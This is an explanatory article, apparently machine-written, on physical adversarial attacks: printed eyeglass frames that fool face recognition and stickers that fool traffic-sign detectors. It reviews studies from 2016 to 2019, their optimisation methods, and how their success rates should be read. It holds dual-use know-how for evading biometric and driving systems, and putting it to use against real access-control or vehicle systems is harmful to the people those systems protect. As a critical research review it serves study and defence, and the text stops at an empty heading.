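# Physical adversarial attacks on face and road-sign recognition: printed glasses and stickers

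## How cameras recognise faces and road signs, and how an input can be made to fool them

Face recognition software identifies a person from a picture, or checks that the person is who they claim to be. People use it to unlock phones and log in to bank accounts, and building operators use it to control access. Traffic sign recognition software detects stop signs and speed limits in video of the road ahead, filmed by a camera behind the windscreen. The car displays the signs to the driver or, in some models, acts on them by itself.

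Both technologies now rely on deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by correcting the network's errors on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make such a network give a wrong output. In a physical attack, the attacker alters the scene in front of the camera, for instance with a printed glasses frame or a sticker on a sign, rather than editing the image file.

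### From a face to a name

A face recognition system first detects faces, marking the rectangles of the image that contain one and passing only those on. Software then aligns each face by shifting, turning and scaling the crop into a standard pose and resizing it to the network's input size. That size was 224 × 224 pixels in *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), the study that introduced adversarial glasses.

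The network turns those pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, worked with one network that produces 4,096 numbers per face and a much smaller one that produces 128. In both, embeddings of the same person's face lie closer together than embeddings of different people's faces.

Some systems then classify the face as one of a fixed set of known people. A last layer converts the embedding into one probability per person, and the system picks the person with the highest. Other systems store an embedding for each enrolled person and measure how similar the new one is to it, which suits a phone that only needs to recognise its owner. Either way, the operator usually sets a threshold below which the system accepts nobody, but this can also reject correct matches. For the small network with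 143 known people, Sharif and colleagues set the threshold at a probability of 0.91. The right person then cleared it only 59% of the time, and a wrong person still cleared it 2% of the time.

### From a street scene to a warning

*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) divides sign recognition into two tasks, finding the sign in the picture and identifying which sign it is. A classifier does only the second task, labelling an image already cropped to one object. A detector does both on the full scene and returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds.

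The difference between classifiers and detectors matters when reading the attack literature. The German dataset GTSRB, which many attack studies use, consists of cropped signs between 15 × 15 and 250 × 250 pixels, while the Chinese dataset TT100K consists of whole street scenes of 2048 × 2048 pixels. A sticker that fools a classifier on cropped signs has not been tested against a detector, and Pavlitska and colleagues found that attacks on classifiers still made up most of the published work in 2023. They also point out that a car has no second source to check its reading of a sign, since lidar, which measures distances with a laser, cannot correct a misread speed limit.

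After detecting signs in individual frames, a car has to combine the detections across frames, a stage that research models mostly lack. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for a short time, typically under three seconds. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the production cars they tested use what they call spatial memorization. Once a car detects a sign, it remembers the sign's type and location and keeps using them for its display and reactions until it passes that location, however long that takes.

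### How the gradient finds a change that works

Training a network requires calculating how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Together these values are called the gradient, and a standard procedure, backpropagation, computes them quickly. An attacker who has the network can keep the weights fixed and use the same procedure to calculate how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

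Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to find adversarial examples for deep networks by searching for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label. They kept all pixel values in their legal range and succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, with changes that people could hardly see.

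*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can be enough. Suppose a model decides whether a picture shows a stop sign by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, with a total above zero meaning "stop sign". A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values (three per pixel), each between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that each value is raised by 1/255 where its weight is positive and lowered by 1/255 where its weight is negative. This is the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Each change adds only about 0.00004 to the total, but together they add about 5.9. If the model converts its total to a probability with the usual logistic curve, a picture with a total of −3, or about a 5% probability of "stop sign", would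 now have a total of +2.9, or about 95%.

In general, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of each change, $m$ the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of values. The effect therefore grows with $n$ even though the change per pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same strength moves the total much less, because its effects mostly cancel out. In the example, it would typically move the total by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

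For a linear model the gradient is simply the list of weights. For a deep network Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the training error $J$ at the given image and took one step along its signs:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\eta$ for the change to the image. This is the fast gradient sign method. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

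The linear explanation is at best incomplete for deep networks. A common type of network is made of many linear pieces joined at their edges, and the explanation depends on the original image and its altered version lying on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path between the two images crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The practical method still works because most attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, so the gradient only has to be a reasonable guide for small changes to the current image.

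### Why a physical attacker makes large changes in a small area

Faint changes all over an image do not survive printing. When Sharif and colleagues altered a whole face digitally, the average change was 1.7 on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use. When they printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the average error per pixel was 22.9, more than ten times as much. An attacker in front of a camera also cannot change the background, such as the wall behind them or the sky behind a stop sign.

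So the attacker gives up on invisibility and takes full control of one region. The result is an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to that region. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write it as

$$x^{adv} = (1 - M)\cdot x + M \cdot p$$

where the mask $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 everywhere else. Outside the mask the photo $x$ stays as it was, and inside it the pattern $p$ replaces the photo altogether.

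The glasses frames of 2016 covered about 6.5% of the aligned face image, or about 3,260 of its 50,176 pixels. In the linear example above, an attacker limited to those pixels needs to change each by about 15 steps out of 255 to move the total by the same 5.9. Changes that large would be easy to see on a bare face but hardly matter on a glasses frame, because people expect frames to have a colour. The attacker can therefore use changes of 100 steps or more, which leaves plenty of margin for errors introduced by the printer and camera.

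Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, showed how far this can go. They wanted a single sticker that would make a classifier report a toaster wherever it lay and whatever else was in view. To get it they optimised the pattern for its average effect:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

$A$ pastes the pattern $p$ into a photo $x$ at location $l$ after a random rotation or scaling $t$, and the optimisation finds the pattern that gives the target label $\hat{y}$ the highest probability on average. Optimising over many simulated views is called expectation over transformation (EOT). In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a network classified a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the pattern beside the banana as a printed sticker, the network classified the scene as "toaster"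 with 99% confidence. A photo of a real toaster, pasted in at the same size, worked far less well. Brown and colleagues believe, but did not test, that such classifiers learn to name whatever stands out most in a picture, and that the pattern stands out more than any real object.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) attributes the losses in printed attacks to the devices, chiefly the printer's colour shifts, and to the surroundings, such as shadow, rotation and bending. Attackers therefore often add two penalties to the optimisation: a non-printability score (NPS) for colours that the printer cannot reproduce, and total variation (TV) for abrupt differences between adjacent pixels, which a camera would not capture accurately.

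### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

Attackers of face recognition systems have one of two goals. In dodging, the attacker lowers the score for their own identity so that the system doesn't recognise them. In impersonation, the attacker raises the score for one chosen person so that the system identifies them as that person. The computation is otherwise the same. Dodging is generally easier because any wrong answer is enough.

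A hiding attack makes a road-sign recognition system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that is not there. Hiding attacks typically use stickers on the real sign, while appearing attacks typically use a printed poster of a whole sign. Many early experiments instead tried to make a classifier label one sign as another, such as a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

The methods described so far need the gradient, so they assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's internals. A black-box attacker can at most see the model's outputs. Someone who wants to fool a phone or a car is normally a black-box attacker, since manufacturers do not publish their models. Such an attacker usually computes the pattern on a surrogate model, whose internals they do know, and hopes for transfer, meaning that the pattern also fools the target model.

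Adversarial examples can transfer from one model to another, but not reliably, as the first experiments showed. Szegedy and colleagues trained two similar networks to read handwritten digits and swapped adversarial examples between them. Examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither. Across all the pairs of models they tried, the error rate on swapped examples ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Brown and colleagues tested their printed toaster patch on a phone app whose model they did not know, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

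### What a success rate counts

Nearly every study reports an attack success rate, which is the share of tries that succeed. But a "try" may be a single photo, a video frame, an attempt to unlock a phone or a drive past a sign, and the same pattern can have a very different success rate for each.

Even for single photos, the success rate depends on how success is defined. In a 2016 test, the system's top answer for a man wearing printed frames was the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photos. When Sharif and colleagues also required the probability to clear an acceptance threshold, the rate fell to 48.48%. In their later study, they applied a threshold from the start and counted a digital impersonation as successful only if the target's probability exceeded 0.92.

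A dodging rate also needs a control, because systems make mistakes even without an attacker. Before Sharif and colleagues added glasses to their training pictures, ordinary-looking computer-generated frames with no adversarial purpose made their larger VGG-based network misidentify people 26.87% of the time. Such frames almost never made it identify the person as a randomly chosen target. A 30% success rate against that network would therefore have been strong evidence that an impersonation attack worked, but weak evidence for a dodging attack.

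Trying to unlock a phone with a face tests the whole product, including any liveness check (a test that a real face is in front of the camera), and the phone either unlocks or it doesn't. An attacker who gets several attempts needs only one to succeed. If a pair of glasses works in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of getting in.

A car sees a sign in many frames as it approaches, so an attack's overall success depends on whether it aims to hide a real sign or make a false one appear. Suppose a car with spatial memorization, which remembers a sign after a single detection, gets 20 chances to detect one. A hiding attack must succeed in all 20 frames. If it has a 90% chance of success in each frame, and the frames are independent, it hides the sign on only 12% of drives. An appearing attack needs only one false detection, so a per-frame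 success rate of just 10% produces a false sign on 88% of drives. Real frames are not independent, since neighbouring ones share the same light and nearly the same angle, so the true figures will be less extreme. Even so, Wang and colleagues proved that in such a car a hiding attack is never easier than an appearing attack with the same per-frame success rate. System-level success, meaning that the whole product is wrong when it matters, therefore has to be measured on the car itself.

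## Printed eyeglass frames, 2016 to 2019

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, printed patterned glasses frames. Three of them wore the frames in front of a camera and got face recognition networks to misidentify them as other people. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognition software, still describes these frames as the foundation of physical attacks on face recognition. The same four researchers published a stronger method in 2019.

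The 2016 study tested white-box attacks on three face-recognition networks. The largest was an existing network that recognised 2,622 celebrities. The researchers built the other two from it by keeping its first 37 layers and training a new final stage on about 40 photos per person. The smallest network recognised five people from the laboratory and five celebrities, and the middle one recognised 140 celebrities and three of the researchers. The researchers had to be in the training data because a network always misidentifies someone it has never seen, so a dodging test with a stranger would show nothing.

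The researchers first made digital changes to the whole face. They tested 20 people, with three photos each, on the 2,622-person network, and every attempt at dodging and impersonation worked. The changes averaged 1.7 steps out of 255, so the average print-and-scan error of 22.9 steps would far exceed them. The error had a standard deviation of 38.2 steps, so it was much larger on some pixels. People also cannot recolour the skin of a face to within two steps.

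In the digital tests, patterns confined to the small area of a glasses frame evaded recognition by all three networks in every attempt. Impersonation always worked on the two smaller networks and worked in 55 of 60 attempts on the largest, which covered 2,622 people. Sharif and colleagues suspected that impersonation was harder with that many people because other identities often lie between the attacker and the target, so the pattern has to push the face past several of them.

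### What the program optimises

For an attacker who wants to pass as person $t$, the program looks for the frame pattern $r$ that solves

$$\arg\min_r \left(\sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x+r),\, t\big) + 0.15 \cdot TV(r) + 0.25 \cdot NPS(r)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $X$ is a set of about 30 photos of the wearer without the printed frames. The loss falls as the network's probability for $t$ rises. The program sums the loss over all the photos to find a single pattern that works across small differences in pose and expression, because a pattern computed from one photo could depend on a detail missing from the next. For dodging, the program instead raises the loss for the wearer's own identity.

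The frames start in one solid colour, such as yellow, and gradient descent adjusts them in up to 300 rounds. In each round, the program moves the frames by up to three pixels horizontally or vertically and rotates them by up to four degrees, because real glasses don't always sit in exactly the same place. This is a narrow form of expectation over transformation (EOT).

The second term, total variation (TV), penalises abrupt colour changes:

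$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

The penalty formula compares each pixel with one vertical and one horizontal neighbour. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel that matches both neighbours adds nothing to the penalty, one that differs from both by 0.1 adds 0.14, and one that differs from both by 0.5 adds 0.71. The penalty therefore favours patches of slowly changing colour, which the camera captures more accurately and which the team also expected to look more natural.

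The third term, the non-printability score (NPS), penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For a single pixel $\hat{p}$ it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours $P$:

$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

Suppose a printer can produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8. Each pixel's score is a penalty equal to the product of its distances from these greys. A pixel of 0.5 is 0.3 away from each, so it scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A pixel of 0.25 is 0.05 from the darker grey and 0.55 from the lighter one, so it scores 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275. A pixel of exactly 0.2 scores zero. The distances are multiplied so that being close to one printable grey is enough to lower the score. If they were added, all three pixels would score 0.6, whether or not they were printable. The score of the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels.

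To find out which colours it could print, the team printed a palette containing a fifth of the colours a screen can show, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photo to 30 representative ones.

Printers also print even the colours within their range inaccurately. The team recorded which colour came out for each colour they requested, and used this map in reverse to choose what to request. For instance, if a request for 0.6 came out as 0.5, they would request 0.6 wherever the pattern needed 0.5.

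A full run took up to 4.4 hours on a laptop, so the team tried few alternatives to the weights 0.15 and 0.25. They printed each frame on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, at a cost of about $0.22, then cut it out and fixed it to the front of a real pair of glasses.

### Three wearers in one room

The first three authors wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The team took 30 to 50 photos per session. Without the printed frames, the networks recognised all three people in every photo, with an average probability above 0.85.

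The table gives the share of photos in which each attack worked. For impersonation, the fifth column includes every photo in which the target was the network's top answer, and the last column includes only those in which the target's probability also exceeded an acceptance threshold.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author, man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
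| 10 people | Second author, woman, 24 | 97.22% | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | First author, man, 24 (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked 97% to 100% of the time. The study compared the printed frames with no printed frames rather than with ordinary glasses, which can cause some errors by themselves. Such errors are unlikely to explain rates this high, especially since the network's average probability for the right person dropped to 0.03 or less in those cases.

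The success of impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. Four of the six success rates were above 87% and two were near 16%, so the average of 68% describes none of them well. The rates are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Each session had 30 to 50 photos, so 87.87% must mean 29 of 33 photos and 48.48% must mean 16 of 33.

Sharif and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the larger one so that both would still accept about 92% of correct matches. When people were not trying to fool the networks, the small one accepted no wrong matches and the larger one accepted 0.4% of them. Rejecting those too would have cut the larger network's correct acceptances to about 41%.

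With the thresholds in place, the average impersonation rate fell from 68% to 54%, and the rates in the two weak cases fell to zero. This weakens the study's suggestion that a rate of one in six might be enough to get past an entry system that allows unlimited attempts, because none of those two wearers' photos would have got past a system that used these thresholds.

With frames of the usual size, which covered about 6% of the image, the first author could not dodge the ten-person network in a single photo. Frames covering 10% of the image raised his success rate to 80% but were more noticeable. He was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training photos. Sharif and colleagues conjectured that the network had learned to treat glasses as evidence for him, and that any frames, adversarial or not, therefore made him easier to recognise. They did not test the conjecture by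 retraining the network, but his results on the 143-person network fit it. He dodged that network in every photo with the normal frames, and its training photos, which included 140 celebrities, probably showed other people in glasses.

These tests cover a small part of the conditions in which a real camera would operate. The wearers had designed the glasses themselves, knew the network, and controlled the light and distance. Sharif and colleagues thought this was realistic for a camera at an indoor doorway, but not for street surveillance.

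### The Face++ experiment was digital

In the 2016 study, the team also attacked Face++, a commercial service run by the Chinese company Megvii. Customers upload labelled photos, the service trains a recogniser on them, and each query returns the three most likely names with confidence scores. The team uploaded the photos used to train their ten-person network. The attack was black-box because they could not see the resulting model.

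The attack has no gradient to work from, so it uses particle swarm optimisation, which tries many candidate patterns at once and moves each one towards the best patterns found so far. A candidate counts as better if the target moves up the system's list of three names or gains confidence relative to the top name. If the target is not on the list, there is no way to rank the candidates, so the program first targets an intermediate person who is on the list and uses the patterns it finds as a starting point for the next step.

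The team tried four pairs of attacker and target, including two chosen as hard cases because the target was not among the three names at the start. All three runs of each pair succeeded. The pairs needed 25, 59, 109 and 134 queries on average, well below the 50,000 a month that a free account allowed. Dodging was easier, since randomly coloured glasses were enough for several photos.

In all of these runs, however, the program pasted the frames into an image file. The team did not print the frames or wear them in front of a camera that fed Face++, so they did not test whether the patterns would survive printing. The program also did not select patterns for their ability to survive it.

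Press reports blurred the difference between printed frames and frames edited onto a photo. Motherboard wrote that the glasses had a 90% success rate against Face++, a figure that does not appear in the study's Face++ results. Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face* (2016) opened by saying that the frames forced "commercial-grade" software to name the wrong person up to 100% of the time, and by mentioning software for the "smile-to-pay" feature of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. It explained only much further down that the researchers had edited the glasses onto a picture. Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition* repeated the claims in the same order. The study showed that printed frames fooled two networks that the team had trained and could inspect, and that frames edited onto photos fooled a ten-person model on a commercial service. It did not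 test Alibaba's payment system.

The team also tried, again only digitally, to stop software from detecting a face at all. They altered the faces in 20 photos and evaded the Viola-Jones detector, then the most widely used, in 19 of them, but the changes averaged 16 steps and were visible to people. When they added accessories such as glasses, a blond wig and a winter hat before making the changes, they succeeded for all 20 photos with changes averaging 3 steps.

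### A network that designs glasses

The 2016 objective has no term for how closely a pattern resembles real glasses. Its total variation (TV) term makes the pattern smooth, but a smooth pattern can still look strange. The team tried several rules to fix this, such as holding some colour channels constant or generating symmetric patterns, but the results either looked wrong or did not fool the network. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) instead trained a network to learn the look of glasses from pictures, a method they called adversarial generative nets (AGNs). Their article, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, is the final version of their 2018 preprint on AGNs.

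An AGN builds on a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real ones. The generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, neither of which needs to produce adversarial examples.

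To get real pictures, the team collected 26,520 images from web searches for glasses and used a classifier to keep the 8,340 that showed only a pair of glasses on a white background. Software then transferred the colours and texture of each pair onto one fixed frame shape twice, with slightly different results, which gave 16,680 training images. The team replaced every colour their printer could not produce with the nearest printable one. After training on these images, the generator could turn any list of 25 random numbers into a plausible frame, but the frames could not yet fool face-recognition systems.

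The attack adds a third network, the face recogniser, and leaves its weights unchanged. Training then alternates between two kinds of round. In one, the discriminator practises on a mixture of real and generated frames. In the other, the program pastes generated frames onto photos of the attacker and calculates two directions in which to change them. Direction $d_1$ would make the frames more convincing to the discriminator, and $d_2$ would make them better at misleading the recogniser. The program shortens the longer of the two to the length of the shorter, so that neither drowns out the other, and combines them:

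$$d = \kappa\, d_1 + (1-\kappa)\, d_2$$

The team tried several values of $\kappa$ and chose 0.25, which makes misleading the recogniser count three times as much as looking real. The generator's weights then move in the direction $d$. Training stops when the recogniser is fooled or after one pass through the glasses images, because longer training produced frames that stood out.

For impersonation, the program measures how well a frame misleads the recogniser as

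$$L = F_t - \sum_{i \neq t} F_i$$

where $F_t$ is the probability of the target and the sum covers everyone else. If the target has 70%, the others share 30% and $L$ is 0.4. The value runs from −1, when the target has no chance, to 1, when the recogniser is certain. For dodging, the program subtracts the wearer's own probability from that of everyone else.

The 2016 method produces one pattern per run, but a trained generator can produce many. For the physical tests, the team sampled 48 frames from each generator and printed the one that did best in simulation.

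### The same wearers, with more movement and changing light

Sharif and colleagues tested the new frames on four recognisers. Two used the VGG network, which has about 269 million weights and was the basis of the 2016 models. The other two used OpenFace, a network of 3.7 million weights for phones and other small devices. One version of each design was trained to recognise ten people and the other 143.

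This time the team also measured the effect of ordinary frames, which had no adversarial purpose, and added pictures of people wearing them to the training data. After this training, the ordinary frames caused the VGG networks to misidentify the wearer in 3% and 5% of digital tests, and the OpenFace networks in 14% and 22%. They caused the networks to identify the wearer as a chosen target in about 1% of tests or fewer.

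Only the three authors from 2016 wore the printed frames. At a fixed distance from the camera, they moved their heads up and down, left and right, and in a circle, covering on average about 13 degrees vertically and 17 degrees horizontally. Each wearer had earlier put on a 3D-printed pair with green marker dots, which the program used to fit the pattern to the glasses at every angle. Each attack produced about 75 video frames for scoring.

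The new eyeglass frames dodged recognition in 97% of video frames on average, and in 81% in the worst case. When the team repeated the tests with the 2016 method, it averaged 67%. Almost all of that gap comes from the first author. For the second and third authors, the old method dodged in 82% to 100% of video frames, with an average of 95%, against 99% for the new one. For the first author, it failed completely on three of the four networks and reached 36% on the fourth, while the new frames averaged 95%. His own glasses had caused problems in 2016 and may have done so again, although by 2019 the networks had trained on pictures of everybody with glasses pasted on.

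When used for impersonation, the new glasses made the target the top answer in an average of 68% of video frames, compared with 31% for the old method. Results again varied widely. The ten-person VGG network identified the second author as Brad Pitt in every video frame, but the larger one identified the same person as Daniel Radcliffe in only 3%.

The 68% average overstates the method's effectiveness because the attackers could switch to another randomly chosen target when an impersonation failed. This happened mainly when the pattern contained extreme colours that the printer could not reproduce. They tried 22 targets to obtain the 12 results. An attacker who had to impersonate one particular person could not switch targets. The comparison with the old method also favours the new one, because it uses only the 12 targets kept for the new frames.

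Acceptance thresholds lowered the success rates, as they had in 2016. The ten-person VGG network classified the third author as Milla Jovovich in 88% of video frames, but the probability it assigned to Jovovich never cleared the threshold. Across all 12 impersonations, an average of 37% of frames cleared it. Four of the impersonations never cleared it, and the other eight did so in more than a fifth of their frames. Sharif and colleagues concluded that some attacks would probably get past even a cautiously tuned system. That seems right for a door camera that checks many frames and unlocks the door after a single match.

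In a separate test, the wearer's head stayed still while a dimmable lamp on the wearer's left raised the room's light from about 110 lux, like a dim corridor, to about 850 lux, like a brightly lit shop. The program had learned beforehand how the printed colours change with the light. Dodging worked in 96% of video frames and impersonation in 61%. Without this preparation, the first author's dodging rate dropped from 88% to 40%, although with a single wearer the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

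The team then fitted a statistical model to all the video frames to separate the factors affecting the attack's success. On the VGG networks, turning or tilting the head 10 degrees away from the camera roughly halved the odds of success. On the OpenFace networks, tilting it up or down by 10 degrees roughly tripled them. The light level made no clear difference. The odds were about two thirds lower for the eyeglass frames with the least printable colours than for those with the most printable, which supports the idea behind the NPS of 2016.

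Other people took part only in digital tests, for which the team trained generators on groups of similar-looking people to find frames that would let strangers dodge recognition. After training on 100 people, a set of ten frames let 92% of the remaining people dodge the larger VGG network and 94% dodge the larger OpenFace network, counting a person as a success if any of the ten worked. The team picked the ten from 100 candidates by their results on the same test photos, so the rates for a new group would probably be lower. Biometric Update's *Researchers design inconspicuous eyeglasses that trick facial recognition systems* reported that roughly 90% of people could use such "universal" glasses and that a 3D printer could make them, but nobody in the study had worn a universal pair.

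Later studies tested adversarial glasses on other people. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022), five volunteers wore 3D-printed glasses in several poses and lighting conditions, and patterns optimised on a simulated 3D face worked better than a simpler baseline. Newer face models were harder to fool. *On adversarial patches* (2019) tested printed patches on glasses and foreheads against ArcFace, one such model, which rated the wearer only slightly more similar to the target than to himself.

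Frames made for one recogniser sometimes worked on another, even though the team had not optimised them for transfer. The team ran camera footage of successful dodging attacks on VGG networks through OpenFace networks, and vice versa. Between 44% and 52% of the successes against VGG carried over to OpenFace, and 20% to 28% carried over in the other direction. Some of the transfer to OpenFace was not due to the adversarial pattern, since ordinary frames already caused those networks to misidentify faces fairly often.

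### Whether people notice the frames

The 2016 study called its frames inconspicuous but did not test this with participants. For the 2019 article, the team ran an online test with 301 people in the United States. It told them that it was developing an algorithm for designing glasses and asked them to label each of 30 pairs as real or computer-made. Half of the pairs were attack frames and half were real designs from the training images. All had the same shape, so participants could judge only colours and texture.

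They labelled the real designs as real 61% of the time, compared with 45% for the new frames from the physical attacks and 34% for those from the 2016 method. The rate was 38% for universal frames and 52% for single-wearer frames made for digital dodging. It was 43% for frames that also had to fool a network trained to detect attacks, and 49% for digital frames that didn't have to.

Individual frames varied widely around these averages. The most convincing 14% of the new physical frames were judged real at least 60% of the time, as were the most convincing half of the real designs. An attacker who can generate many frames could pick one from that 14%, but it would also have to fool the recogniser, and the study did not report how often a frame does both.

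The test is also weak evidence of how a guard at an entrance would react. Participants knew that some of the frames were computer-made and were looking for them, which probably made them more suspicious than a passer-by. But they saw only flat pictures of the frames, not a person wearing a glossy paper print stuck to the front of a pair of glasses.

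## Whether a printed pattern survives changes of distance and angle

The people who wore the printed glasses stayed at a fixed distance from the camera. A car's camera moves towards a road sign, so the sign grows in the image and its angle changes. In 2016 and 2017, three groups of researchers published conflicting evidence on whether a printed pattern could keep working under such changes.

### Printed images photographed from straight ahead

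Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, altered photos to fool a standard classifier of everyday objects. They printed each altered photo beside its original on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Codes in the corners of each page let software straighten the picture, cut out each photo and restore its original size.

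The table compares two of their methods. The one-step method is the fast gradient sign method, and the many-step method moves the image in small steps towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. Each row starts from 102 randomly chosen photos, and the second column gives the largest change to any pixel value, on the 0-to-255 scale. The last column is the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that printing and photographing undid.

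| Method | Largest change | Correct on altered files | Correct on altered prints | Correct on unaltered prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| One step | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% |
| Many steps | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Many steps | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

The iterative method was the most effective on image files but the least effective on prints. With changes of up to 4 steps, the network was about as accurate on prints altered by this method as on unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the method relies on subtler patterns, which the printer and camera are more likely to destroy.

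Many of the one-step patterns survived, although nobody had designed them for printing and their changes were smaller than the average print-and-scan error that Sharif and colleagues measured. Much of that error is probably random noise, which affects the network far less than a targeted change.

However, the set-up removed most effects of distance and angle. The software straightened and resized every photo, so each pattern reached the network at nearly the size and orientation the researchers had computed it for.

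### A camera that moves past the sign

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested what happens without that correction. They altered 100 cropped photos of stop signs to make YOLO, a widely used detector, miss them. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the sheets were much smaller than real signs, these distances simulated the view from a car several metres away.

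The strongest patterns tested at 0.5 m came from a many-step method. YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered with them at that distance, compared with 65% of the unaltered signs. At 1.5 m it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the patterns no longer made a difference. But the test at 1.5 m is weak, because YOLO detected only about 28 unaltered signs, and an attack could show an effect only on those.

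In one test, however, the patterns seemed more effective from further away, which Lu and colleagues think was because these patterns were coarser. The group had computed one-step patterns on a sign classifier for 30 other photos and tested the prints on YOLO. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 m, it detected 7% (about two signs) and 30% (about nine), respectively.

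For a road test, the group attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames per second. The detector rarely misread an altered sign. On one drive, it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

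The paper's title is stronger than its experiment supports. The experiment used patterns that were each optimised for a single view, so the results show only that ordinary methods produce fragile patterns. The paper leaves open whether a pattern could be made to work from most distances and angles.

### What a camera does to a pattern

The main effect of distance is a loss of resolution. An object of width $W$ at distance $d$ has a width in the image of

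$$w = \frac{fW}{d}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide covers about 19 pixels at 40 m and 75 pixels at 10 m. A 10 cm sticker on the sign covers 2.5 pixels at 40 m and 10 pixels at 10 m.

Suppose the sticker has black and white stripes, each 1 cm wide. At 10 m each stripe is one pixel wide and may just be visible. At 40 m each pixel covers four stripes, so the camera records an almost even grey. Many detectors also shrink the image before analysing it, which removes more detail.

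Viewing the sign at an angle narrows the pattern further. At 60 degrees from straight ahead, a flat sign appears half as wide as it does from the front, so the sticker at 40 m is about 1.3 pixels wide. Perspective also makes the near side of the sign look larger than the far side.

Motion blur gets worse as the car approaches the sign. If a car drives at 50 km/h past a sign 3 m to the side of the camera's path, and each exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, the sign moves about a quarter of a pixel in the image during an exposure at 40 m and about 4 pixels at 10 m. Four pixels is almost half the width of the sticker at that distance, so blur can hide fine detail even in a close view.

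The camera also sets the exposure automatically, and if the sign is too bright for that exposure, its lightest colours all become white. Colour processing, which corrects for the tint of the light, can shift every colour in the pattern, and compression discards fine detail.

Kurakin and colleagues tested some of these effects separately on image files whose pixel values had been changed by up to 16 steps. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step attacks and fewer than 20% of the attacks that aimed for the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% or 90% of many-step attacks.

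### Optimising for many views at once

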